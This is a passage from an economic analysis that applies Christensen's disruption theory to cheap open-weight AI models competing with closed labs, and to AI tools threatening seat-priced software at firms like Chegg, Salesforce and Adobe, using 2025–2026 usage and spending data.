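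Anyone who applies the theory to AI can avoid circular reasoning by recording the evidence before the outcome is known. For overshoot, they can use Christensen's own check, which is whether a particular group of customers still pays extra for better performance. Falling prices alone don't show overshoot, because buyers may spend the savings on more capable models, as OpenRouter's mostly did. Fast technical progress doesn't guarantee overshoot either. The experts seldom found it even in computing, where they said companies tended to use extra power to make products easier for new customers.

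A forecast also needs a definition of losing for the incumbent and a deadline. Even in cases that Christensen and Raynor chose themselves, 38 percent of incumbents did not flounder, so an incumbent's survival should not be surprising. Survival doesn't refute the theory either, because a company can lose the cheap end of its market and still look healthy for years, as the integrated steel mills did. The useful measure is the incumbent's share of the market the entrant has attacked, tracked long enough to distinguish a temporary setback like Seagate's from a permanent loss.

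## Cheap open-weight models against the leading AI labs

The AI companies that most resemble the minimills are the makers of low-priced open-weight models. Most are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). The incumbents are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to closed models. Some entrants are very large. Alibaba is one of China's biggest companies, and Amazon, which released the open-weight model Ergo in December 2026, also resells Anthropic's models through its cloud business.

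### The gap in capability and price

Sebastian Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, led the open-weight models on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis on December 3, 2026. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and tracks what its customers spend on AI, described open models as only a few months behind the best closed ones in its August report, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

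In Amazon's own coding test, its open-weight model Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

Whether Ergo is the better buy depends on how easily the customer can spot a failure. Suppose an attempt costs $10 with Opus and $1 with Ergo. A customer who can check the result for free should try Ergo first and pass the failures to Opus. Every task then costs $1, and the 35 in 100 that Ergo fails cost another $10, so the average is $4.50. The customer also gets at least as many working results as with Opus alone.

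Now suppose that failures go unnoticed until later and each costs F to repair. The expected cost per task is $1 + 0.35F with Ergo and $10 + 0.15F with Opus, so Opus is cheaper overall when F is more than $45. A bug in a payment system could easily cost more than that to repair, but a clumsy sentence in a meeting summary would not. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), written for PitchBook, similarly argues that models with the highest token prices can complete work at the lowest cost.

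Buyers pay an average of about $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and about $0.70 for closed ones, according to figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, cited in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). These averages cover different kinds of work, so they don't show what a customer would save on a particular job. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN puts the price difference at about six to one for models of similar capability. Matsuoka judges that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was that much cheaper than the leading closed models in mid-2026 and equalled or beat them on tests of long coding and agent tasks.

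### Tokens and spending

Open-weight models handled 78 percent of tokens on OpenRouter in the week of November 23, 2026, up from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Chinese developers account for 83 percent of the open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网's coverage of the report, *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

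Token counts exaggerate the change because of AI agents, programs that call a model many times to complete one task. An agent usually resends its earlier instructions and files to the model at every step. If it sends 50,000 tokens of files at each of ten steps, the platform counts 500,000 tokens, although only 50,000 of them are different. Providers cache the repeated text and charge about an eighth of the normal input price for it. On OpenRouter, agents sent 79 percent of the tokens in November but made only 21 percent of the requests.

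The average price of a million tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 in late November. OpenRouter attributes 33 percent of that fall to caching, 28 percent to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, and 16 percent to a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. Much of the fall would therefore have happened even if nobody had switched to an open-weight model.

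Spending on closed models also grew. Total spending on OpenRouter rose to 8.4 times its January level. If closed models received nearly three-quarters of it in November, their revenue there grew at least sixfold, even if they had received every dollar in January. In steel, the integrated mills gave up rebar in a slow-growing market, so their sales fell as they lost share. In a market growing as fast as OpenRouter, a closed lab can lose half its share of tokens and still sell far more than before.

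Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes a monthly index of the AI traffic through its gateway. *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
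|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports that the October edition put open-weight models above 70 percent of tokens. Based on the token and spending shares, the average closed token cost about six times as much as the average open-weight one in July and about eight times as much in August. Open-weight models gained share of spending even though the price gap widened.

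Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures don't reflect discounts. Its open-weight share includes only four Chinese labs that serve their own models, so it probably understates the share of all open-weight models.

Larger companies have been slower to change but are moving in the same direction. Databricks, which sells data systems to large organisations, tracks the AI traffic of thousands of them. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 7.3 percent of these organisations' tokens in July to 30.9 percent in November. Menlo Ventures surveyed 400 decision-makers at American companies in September and put the open-weight share of tokens at 19 percent. A second Chinese article, 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026), puts the open-weight share of those companies' model spending at 4 percent.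 The two shares are consistent with Menlo's prices, since 19 percent of tokens at $0.13 and 81 percent at $0.70 would make open models about 4 percent of spending.

Ramp's customers have spent the least on open models. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that 6.4 percent of businesses that spend on AI used a platform offering open models, up from 4.5 percent in January (Fortune, 2026). These platforms also sell closed models, so the share of businesses using open models is probably lower. By December, open models accounted for about 1 percent of business spending on AI, according to *Addressing myths on business AI spend* by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian (2026). This estimate excludes companies that run open models on their own computers.

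| Buyers | Reported by | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter customers, late November | OpenRouter | 78% | just over 25% |
| Applications on Vercel's gateway, August | Vaughan-Nichols | 56% | 14% |
| Large organisations on Databricks, November | Blake | 31% | no figure |
| American companies in Menlo's survey, September | 观察者网 and 凤凰网 | 19% | 4% |
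| American businesses that use Ramp, December | Kharazian | no figure | about 1% |

The rows are ordered by how easily buyers can switch models. OpenRouter and Vercel exist to let customers change models, which takes one line of code on Vercel. A company that wants only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and never appear in either platform's figures. Those figures may show what other buyers will do later, or only what the most price-conscious buyers do.

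OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who studied its data in 2025, estimated its share at under 1 percent. Other comparisons give it a larger share. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*, reported that it handled more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, when OpenAI's API handled about 8.6 trillion. Still, Menlo estimated open-weight use in September 2026 at about 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month, which is nearly OpenRouter's total for the whole year to November.

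### Why buyers passed over cheaper models in 2025

Using 2025 data, Nagle and Yue found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' measured performance at about 87 percent lower prices, yet received only about a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter. They concluded that price and test scores could not explain why users chose closed models, and suggested causes such as the cost of switching, brand loyalty and lack of information.

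*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study by economists from MIT, Boston University and Microsoft, found that open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones at the same measured intelligence but never had more than 30 percent of tokens. The study also compared the prices of about 150 combinations of model and provider. Measured intelligence accounted for only 10 percent of the variation in price. Adding other features, such as a model's age and how much text it can handle, raised this to about 45 percent, and adding the developer's name raised it to more than half. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* (whoisnnamdi, 2026) explains the study in detail.

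Price had a modest effect on sales. A 10 percent price cut led to about 10 percent more use, so the seller's revenue stayed about the same. Just over half of OpenRouter's users used only one model, and many of the others sent nearly all their work to one. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, described a related pattern, the "glass slipper" effect, in which a customer builds its systems around the first model that solves its problem and stays with that model.

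The economists had two possible explanations for why buyers neglected open models. The tests might have missed real differences in quality, or buyers might have undervalued open models because of weaker brands, worries about privacy and less customer support. Under the first explanation, buyers needed the extra performance, so they were not overserved. Under the second, many would have accepted a cheaper product if persuaded to try it.

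OpenRouter's account of 2026 better supports the first explanation. In January and February, only a few developers had models that worked well as agents. Customers moved quickly once open-weight models could do the same work, which suggests that brand loyalty had been weak. But the cost of running agents also grew over the same months, giving buyers a new reason to care about price, so the data can't separate the effects of capability and price. Agents now send most of the tokens, so neither study's estimate of how buyers respond to price is a safe guide to the current market. The share that had seemed stable at about 30 percent in 2025 held for only a few more months.

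### Do the leading models overshoot?

The Christensen Institute, a think tank that Christensen co-founded, has tried to measure overshoot in AI directly. In the institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* (November 2026), Chris Selland describes building a small system to forecast the World Cup and finding that it did not need a frontier model. Selland suspected that many buyers did not need one either, and built an "overshoot index" to find out.

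The index uses daily records of which models OpenRouter's customers choose and how many tokens they send to each. By late October it covered more than 190 trillion tokens a week. Its premise is revealed preference, the idea that buyers' choices are better evidence than their statements or models' test scores. If customers who could use any model send their work to weaker and cheaper ones, the best models offer more than those jobs require.

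Customer usage is a better test of overshoot than comparing scores, since overshoot depends on the customer. But the result depends heavily on whether one counts tokens or dollars. In OpenRouter's November data, 78 percent of tokens went to open-weight models, which looks like widespread overshoot. Nearly three-quarters of spending, however, went to closed models, which suggests that customers still pay extra for performance when it matters. Christensen's own check is whether customers still pay more for further improvement, which favours counting dollars.

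Anthropic's Fable 5 was the most capable model on the market in August, but it cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Uptake was weak, and Ramp concluded that there was an upper limit on what businesses would pay for capability. In Ramp's data, frontier models' share of tokens then fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent in September. Some companies told Ramp that they had made a cheaper model the default for all staff. The average price businesses paid had fallen by 41 percent since March, from $1.15 per million tokens to $0.68.

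Most of these customers were moving to cheaper closed models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Kharazian attributed the lower price partly to customers trading down and partly to price cuts by the labs. This is still a form of overshoot, but the sales stayed with the incumbents.

By December, Kharazian had come to reject the popular idea that most companies don't need the best models. Frontier models, defined as those that cost more than $15 per million output tokens, account for 25.2 percent of a business's AI spending in the first month it spends $100 on AI, and 64 percent by the 21st month. Overserved customers should instead shift toward cheaper models as they learn what they need. However, only businesses that started by early 2025 have reached their 21st month, and these early adopters may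 have more demanding work than later ones. Frontier models also accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October, up from 67.7 percent, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

The disagreement is smaller when we compare tasks instead of companies. In 2025, programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while much less capable models dominated translation and role-play, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. In Ramp's newer data, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. The share from customer service and support grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent, and Kharazian expects this work to rely on faster, cheaper models.

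Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 the default models for all its engineers in mid-2026, according to 凤凰网. It moved routine jobs such as code review and document summaries away from OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models. Its AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing rapidly. Lindy, a startup with 25 employees, replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default in June because its monthly AI bill had exceeded its payroll. It reported saving about 95 percent, with the same success rate and slightly slower responses. Both companies reported their own results, and companies whose switch went badly are less likely to publicise it.

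Open-weight models therefore have a low-end foothold, so the answer to the first question of the four-part test is yes. That foothold is in routine tasks, often at companies that also buy frontier models, so an incumbent can lose work without losing the customer. In steel, by contrast, rebar and car bodies usually had different buyers. The 2025 studies and Amazon's test all found a performance gap, so the answer to the second question, whether the product was worse at first, is also yes.

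### Moving upmarket

Moonshot and Z.ai began to move upmarket in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, both designed for agents that work on long tasks. By the end of July, the average request to Kimi K3 was as large as the average request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The two developers accounted for all of the increase in open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway that month.

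Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's cheapest model cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price, so Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 must have cost at least two-thirds of the average, which was roughly the price of Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5. The average Anthropic token cost about 2.2 times the gateway average. Moonshot and Z.ai had therefore moved far above the bottom of the market but still charged well below Anthropic's usual price.

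Token volume and spending also differ among the open-weight developers. In Menlo's survey, Kimi received 61 percent of American companies' spending on open models and DeepSeek 15 percent, although DeepSeek handled far more tokens on Vercel's gateway. DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August.

Open weights make it difficult to profit from moving upmarket, because any hosting company can offer the same model. OpenRouter counted 131 hosting providers in 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. If Moonshot charged far more than the cost of running Kimi, another host could undercut it. In steel, the price of each product that minimills started making stayed high until the last integrated mill left that market, but rival hosts can push down the price of an open-weight model as soon as they have the weights.

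A developer that wants to earn money from a better model therefore has a reason to keep it closed, at least for a while. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and did not release the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and released its weights twelve days later. Neither decision proves that the developer is moving upmarket as the minimills did. Alibaba may have withheld the weights for other reasons, and Moonshot may only have needed the twelve days to prepare the release.

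Competition at the low end of the market also limits what developers can charge. Roytburg reports a fierce price war among DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Amazon and Meta now offer open-weight models as well, and both can afford to earn little on them because they make their money elsewhere. The better minimills escaped falling prices by moving upmarket, but AI prices may collapse before developers have earned enough to pay for the next model.

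On the third question, open-weight models have started to move upmarket, and those doing so are still cheaper than the models their developers aim to displace. It is too early to tell whether the developers can keep moving upmarket while keeping prices lower. In July, DeepSeek accounted for nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending on coding.

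### Why the leading labs may be safe

Ben Thompson argued in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that the leading labs would be fine. In his July 2026 newsletter with Sharp, he called Kimi K3 very good but said that the threat wasn't new and that the frontier labs still had a real advantage. He was more worried about American cybersecurity policy, and wanted the United States to enable its own open alternatives.

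The spending data since July mostly support Thompson. Menlo estimates that companies' spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, and that the share going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50 to 69 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in this result. Kharazian, who reports owning no stock in any AI company, also found in December that only a small part of Ramp customers' AI spending goes to open models. The American labs responded to the Chinese models by offering strong models at low prices. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, which made it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

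Owning old computers may give incumbents a further advantage. When a language model writes text, its speed depends mainly on how quickly the computer can read data from memory, so Matsuoka measures cost in dollars per petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data moved:

cost per petabyte = (purchase cost + electricity + operations, all per hour) / petabytes moved per hour

A company that has already paid for its computers can ignore the purchase cost when it decides whether a sale is worth making. A newcomer can't, because it still has to buy them. This is the comparison for 2026, using Matsuoka's assumptions and two of Nvidia's AI chips:

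| | Older H100 chip, already paid for | New GB300 chip, bought in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and operations per hour | $0.32 | $0.40 |
| Purchase cost per hour | none | about $2.36 |
| Data moved per hour | 6.0 petabytes | 15.8 petabytes |
| Cost per petabyte | $0.054 | $0.174 |

At a market price of $0.10 per petabyte, an incumbent with the old chip would earn 4.6 cents and an entrant buying the new one would lose 7.4 cents. The incumbent can keep its price in this range for as long as the new chip lasts, which would keep the entrant from ever recovering its investment. Once paid off, the new chip would also be cheap to run, but the entrant would first have to survive several years of losses while incumbents kept adding paid-off machines. Matsuoka expects the entrant's cost to be nearly twice the incumbent's in 2027 and three to four times as high by 2030.

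The argument is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic than it looks, because Matsuoka uses "incumbent" for whoever owns old hardware, and the leading labs rent much of theirs. Anthropic, for example, leases a data centre with more than 200,000 chips from xAI for about $1.25 billion a month. A cloud company with paid-off chips can use them to run DeepSeek's models as easily as anyone else's. Owning old hardware protects Google and Amazon, which have large fleets, and it may help the makers of open-weight models by giving their models somewhere cheap to run.

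Very large models are a partial exception, because older machines lose some of their advantage in running them. Holding GLM 5.2 in memory takes about ten H100 chips, compared with three GB300s. But developers keep finding ways to compress models, which moves more work back to the older chips.

### Why they may not be

Open-weight models can hurt the leading labs without winning many customers. Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, whose small market share still limits what the large carriers can charge. If a lab keeps a customer by cutting its price in half, the customer's tokens still count toward the lab's market share, but the lab loses half the revenue. In September, OpenAI's average price among Ramp's customers was 38 percent lower than on August 1, and Anthropic's was 22 percent lower.

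Labs whose models are neither the best nor the cheapest are most at risk. On OpenRouter, Anthropic had only about 12 percent of tokens in August but about half of the spending, while open models handled the cheap, high-volume work. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that closed models without a clear lead in capability have no room in the market between the leading models and the cheap ones. Google's results that summer fit this argument. Its share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, and in consumer applications most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek. Google accounted for most of the fall in the top four labs' share of spending, from at least 93 percent to 89 percent.

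Anthropic looked strongest in the same data. It received 65 percent of July spending while handling 30 percent of tokens, and its average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of all other developers. The return of its most expensive model, Fable 5, after a suspension explains part of this. But the integrated steel mills' margins also improved each time they lost a low-end product, so a rising premium doesn't show whether Anthropic was safe or retreating. Anthropic had no model for customers who wanted the lowest price, and Vercel notes that cutting costs on Anthropic "means leaving Anthropic."

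About 1 percent of the businesses on Ramp's platform produce 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue there. Most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and they can easily switch models. If programming tasks stopped needing a frontier model, much of that revenue could quickly move to cheaper models.

Rising training costs make cheap open-weight models more dangerous to the leading labs. Matsuoka projects that a frontier model will cost $18 billion to $38 billion to train in 2030, up from about $1.5 billion in 2026. Training an open model further to match the previous generation's capability would cost about $5 million. The labs would then have to recover their costs from the minority of customers who need the newest capability, before cheaper models reached it. Matsuoka considers five scenarios for the industry and gives a price crash a 25 percent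 probability, as high as any other scenario's. These projections depend on assumptions about memory prices and demand four years ahead, and training costs may grow more slowly if the labs cannot finance them.

The labs have given up much of the cheap work but have fought for the rest with lower prices and better models, so the answer to the fourth question is so far mostly no. Programming will provide the best evidence, because it produces most of the labs' business revenue and its customers have been the quickest to pay for better models. As a baseline, Anthropic received more than 80 percent of coding spending on Vercel's gateway in July 2026. If open-weight models took half of the coding spending there by the end of 2028 while still costing much less, this would closely match Christensen's theory. If they had most of the coding tokens by then but only a tenth of the spending, they would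 have limited the labs' prices without displacing them.

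## AI tools against subscription software and services

Cheaper AI also threatens companies that don't sell models. A software company that charges per seat can reduce its own revenue by selling a good AI agent, because if the agent does the work of several people, the customer needs fewer seats.

### Why seat pricing is exposed

Suppose a retailer employs 100 customer service staff and pays a software company $1,200 a year per seat, or $120,000 in total. The software company then adds an AI agent that can handle 40 percent of the conversations alone. The retailer now needs only 60 staff and cancels 40 seats at the next renewal, so the software company's seat revenue falls to $72,000.

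The agent now handles 100,000 conversations a year, and the software company must earn an extra $0.48 on each one to replace the $48,000 it lost. In general,

seat revenue lost per task = yearly price of a seat / tasks one user completes in a year

If each conversation also costs $0.20 in computing, the software company loses money on its agent at any price below $0.68. An entrant that sells only an agent has no seat revenue to lose, so it makes money at any price above $0.20.

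| Price per conversation | Gain for the company that sells seats | Gain for the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.32 | $1.80 |
| $1.00 | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| $0.50 | −$0.18 | $0.30 |

The middle column assumes that the retailer would otherwise keep all 100 seats. If the entrant will sell the retailer an agent anyway, the software company loses those seats whatever it does, so selling its own agent is worth as much to it as selling one is to the entrant. Gilbert and Newbery analysed the same choice between protecting old profits and preempting a rival in the case of patents.

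Seat prices are small compared with wages. If each member of staff costs the retailer $50,000 a year, a conversation costs it $20 in wages. At $2 per conversation, a tenth of that, the agent would bring the software company $200,000 a year, more than all 100 seats did. Charging per conversation can therefore earn more than charging per seat, as long as few rivals offer an equally good agent. With many rivals, the price falls towards the $0.20 computing cost of each conversation, and the software company is left with $72,000 from seats and very little from the agent.

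When the agent fails to resolve a conversation, the retailer still pays under usage pricing, but the seller bears the cost under outcome pricing. If the agent resolves 60 percent of the conversations it attempts, each success costs the seller about $0.33 in computing, instead of the $0.20 it would cost if every attempt succeeded. Both methods make the retailer's bill harder to predict, because it rises in a busy month.

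Contracts delay the loss of revenue from seat cuts, just as they delay the effect of a price cut. If a third of customers renew each year and each cuts its seats by 40 percent at renewal, seat revenue falls by only about 13 percent in the first year. New customers and price rises could hide much of that loss, so a company's revenue can keep growing while its customers plan to buy fewer seats.

### Chegg and free chatbots

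Chegg is the clearest case of an AI product taking customers from a paid service. It sells students step-by-step homework help from its library for roughly $15 to $20 a month. Chegg's annual filing, *Form 10-K* (2026), reports that the library holds over a hundred million pieces of learning content. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer many of the same questions for free.

Chegg reported 2.6 million subscribers in the second quarter of 2025, 40 percent fewer than a year earlier. Its revenue has continued to fall. The figures below come from company announcements (Chegg, 2025; Chegg, 2026) and two news reports, StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026).

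| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $77.7 million | −43% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $72.7 million | −49% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $51.9 million | −51% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $46.5 million | −40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (Chegg's forecast) | $38–40 million | −45% to −48% |

Chegg's third-quarter revenue in 2026 was about a third of its level two years before. Revenue from Academic Services, its homework business, halved in a year, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million. Dan Rosensweig, its chief executive, said AI had "hit our business hard", and the company attributed the decline to less traffic on its site, fewer subscribers and wider use of free and paid AI services.

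Chegg responded early. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, it announced a study assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and it later built its own language models for academic subjects. It still lost students, and it could not have kept them by cutting prices because its rivals were free. In May and October 2025 it announced layoffs totaling about 640 jobs, or 56 percent of its workforce. In October it also divided its business into two units. Academic Services would generate cash, and Chegg Skilling, which sells language lessons and workplace training, would provide growth.

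Chegg's case meets the first three parts of the four-part test. The first chatbot users were people willing to accept rougher answers for free, including many students who had never paid for Chegg, so chatbots had both a low-end and a new-market foothold. Early chatbots often made mistakes in mathematics and science, while Chegg had solutions from subject experts. The models then became much better at both subjects, and students could still use them for free.

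The answer to the fourth question is also yes, since Chegg has given up on growth in homework help. But unlike the integrated steel mills, whose margins rose as they withdrew, Chegg was losing its main business, and its gross margin fell from 59 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to a forecast 46 to 48 percent for the last quarter of 2026. Chegg had expected its new business, Skilling, to keep growing by more than 10 percent a year, but Skilling's revenue was 6 percent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before.

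Chegg also has little time left to live off its old business. Its adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and various one-off costs) fell from $13.3 million to $5.4 million in a year, and the company forecast about $1 million for the final quarter of 2026. But it has paid off its debts, and it had $43.6 million of cash and investments at the end of September 2026, down from $49 million, net of debt, a year earlier.

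Some of Chegg's loss came from how students found it. The company relied on search engines for visitors, and Rosensweig blamed AI for reducing traffic from such sources across consumer businesses. A student who gets an answer on the search page never sees Chegg's offer. Christensen's theory describes customers who compare two products and choose the cheaper one, but some of the customers Chegg lost never made that comparison.

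Other study and writing services also lost visitors, though a smaller share than Chegg. *Chegg loses 61% of web visits as chatbots gain 90.82% YoY* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by OneLittleWeb of 9,531 online tools through April 2026. Visits fell by 61 percent at Chegg, 29 percent at the flashcard service Quizlet, 25 percent at the paraphrasing tool QuillBot and 15 percent at the writing checker Grammarly. Translation sites lost 22.5 percent as a group. Grammarly may have lost the least because it works inside the programs where people write, so its users have less reason to visit its website or paste their text into a chatbot. Web visits don't measure revenue, and they may not measure use well for a tool like Grammarly.

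### Salesforce and its agents

Salesforce is much better protected than Chegg because companies keep their sales and support records in its software. It has mostly charged by the seat, and its AI agent product is called Agentforce.

Salesforce has changed how it charges for agents several times. Agentforce went on sale in October 2024 at $2 per conversation. In May 2025 the company added Flex Credits, which customers spend at $0.10 for each action an agent takes. At that rate, an agent that needs five actions to answer a question costs $0.50, and one that needs twenty costs $2.

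The change from seat-based to usage-based pricing has not gone in one direction. By December 2025 some customers wanted fixed prices again because they valued a predictable bill. In CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*, Miguel Milano, Salesforce's chief revenue officer, said customers had asked for a fixed-cost contract, the Agentic Enterprise License Agreement, to avoid paying by consumption. Salesforce sold 16 of these in the quarter, each worth millions of dollars, and was negotiating about 100 more. Sales of seat-based offers for Agentforce and the company's data product doubled in a year.

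A fixed price also suits Salesforce, since the customer's payment no longer depends on how many people use the software. But Salesforce must pay for the extra computing if the customer uses the agents heavily. That risk was small in 2025. Salesforce (2025) reported that Agentforce had processed 3.2 trillion tokens. That would cost $3.2 million at $1 per million tokens, which is close to what Ramp's customers paid on average in early 2026. Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025) put the yearly recurring revenue of Agentforce and the data product together at nearly $1.4 billion, so the computing would cost less than 0.3% of that revenue.

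Salesforce's Agentforce has grown quickly but is still a small part of the company. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of its launch, according to the Fortune commentary *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques et al., 2026). Salesforce expects total revenue of about $46.3 billion this fiscal year, so Agentforce's share is roughly 3 percent.

Salesforce stopped reporting Agentforce's revenue in its results of December 2, 2026, and reported usage instead. Jadeja (2026), in *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders*, asks whether the change hides a slowdown. Salesforce's agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period on a restated basis, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026).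 Usage growth is weak evidence of income growth because the price per task can fall and some customers pay a fixed amount. A company can have good reasons to stop publishing a figure, such as selling agents bundled with other products, but outsiders have lost the best direct evidence of whether agent revenue is replacing seat revenue.

Total revenue is a rougher measure. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter to October 31, up 13 percent. Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce did not yet own a year earlier, contributed $470 million. Without it, total revenue grew about 8.5 percent, compared with 9 percent in the same quarter of 2025, and subscription revenue grew about 10 percent in both quarters. Salesforce raised its list prices by an average of 6 percent in August 2025, and customers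 pay the increase when they renew, so part of the growth probably came from higher prices rather than more users.

Signed contracts show a change sooner than revenue does. The table's 2025 figures come from Salesforce, and its 2026 figures come from Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026).

| Contracted future revenue | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
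| Due within a year | $29.4 billion | $33.6 billion | +14% |
| Due later | $30.1 billion | $31.7 billion | +5% |
| Total | $59.5 billion | $65.3 billion | +10% |

The growth rates that Salesforce published in 2025 imply that its contracted revenue due later had grown by about 13 percent in the previous year, so growth has slowed sharply even though the total now includes Informatica's contracts. Customers may have avoided long commitments because they expected to need fewer seats, or a few large customers may not have reached their renewal dates. One year's figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

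Salesforce doesn't yet fit the pattern of disruption. Investors feared that agents made by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would do the sales and support work and use Salesforce only as a database. Such agents can start with routine questions, as a low-end entrant would, and they are worse at first because they lack the customer's history. But there is little evidence that they have taken customers from Salesforce by being cheaper, and Salesforce has not left this work to them. It was selling its own agent within two years of ChatGPT's release, and it did not charge per seat.

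### Adobe and cheap images

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, competes with image generators and simple design tools such as Canva, which has a free version. These tools' early users were largely people who needed a poster or a picture for a social media post and would never have learned Photoshop, giving the tools a new-market foothold. They were also worse by professional standards, since users could not control the details of a generated image or edit it layer by layer.

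Adobe competed with the new AI image generators by releasing its own, Firefly, in March 2023, less than a year after the first ones became popular. It built Firefly into Photoshop that year. It also offers Adobe Express, a cheap, simple design tool with a free version. But in June 2025 it raised the price of its main product, the full set of programs, for individuals in North America from about $60 to about $70 a month and included more AI features.

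Adobe raised its price by a sixth, which a company that fears cheaper rivals would not normally do. It may have judged that professionals, who earn their living with its programs, would pay more for AI inside the tools they already knew. For them, AI was a sustaining innovation. Adobe's revenue grew from $21.5 billion in fiscal 2024 to about $23.8 billion in fiscal 2025, so the increase probably did not drive many customers away in its first months.

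Adobe's total revenue can't show how it is doing among occasional users, who pay least and have the most reason to leave. Revenue could still rise if half of the people who buy a single cheap program left and professionals paid 17 percent more. The third question, whether the cheaper tools are moving up to mainstream customers, is still open for Adobe, and the answer to the fourth is no.

### Software that customers write for themselves

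Customers can also replace a subscription by having an AI model write the program instead of buying from a competitor. Aslanyan (2026) argues in *The State of AI and Software Engineering* that the cost of producing a line of working code fell faster between 2024 and 2026 than ever before. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI companies, connects this with Christensen's work in its essay *The Innovator's DiLLMa*. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees competing cost pressures in AI software* (2026) dates the essay to December 7, 2026.

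The essay's first argument is that standard software has to compromise between the needs of many users, which is expensive. A business that builds a tool for one task avoids that expense, and the people who do the task can shape the tool themselves. Many customers use only a small part of a large product. In Christensen's terms they are overserved, and a custom tool that does only what they need is a low-end substitute.

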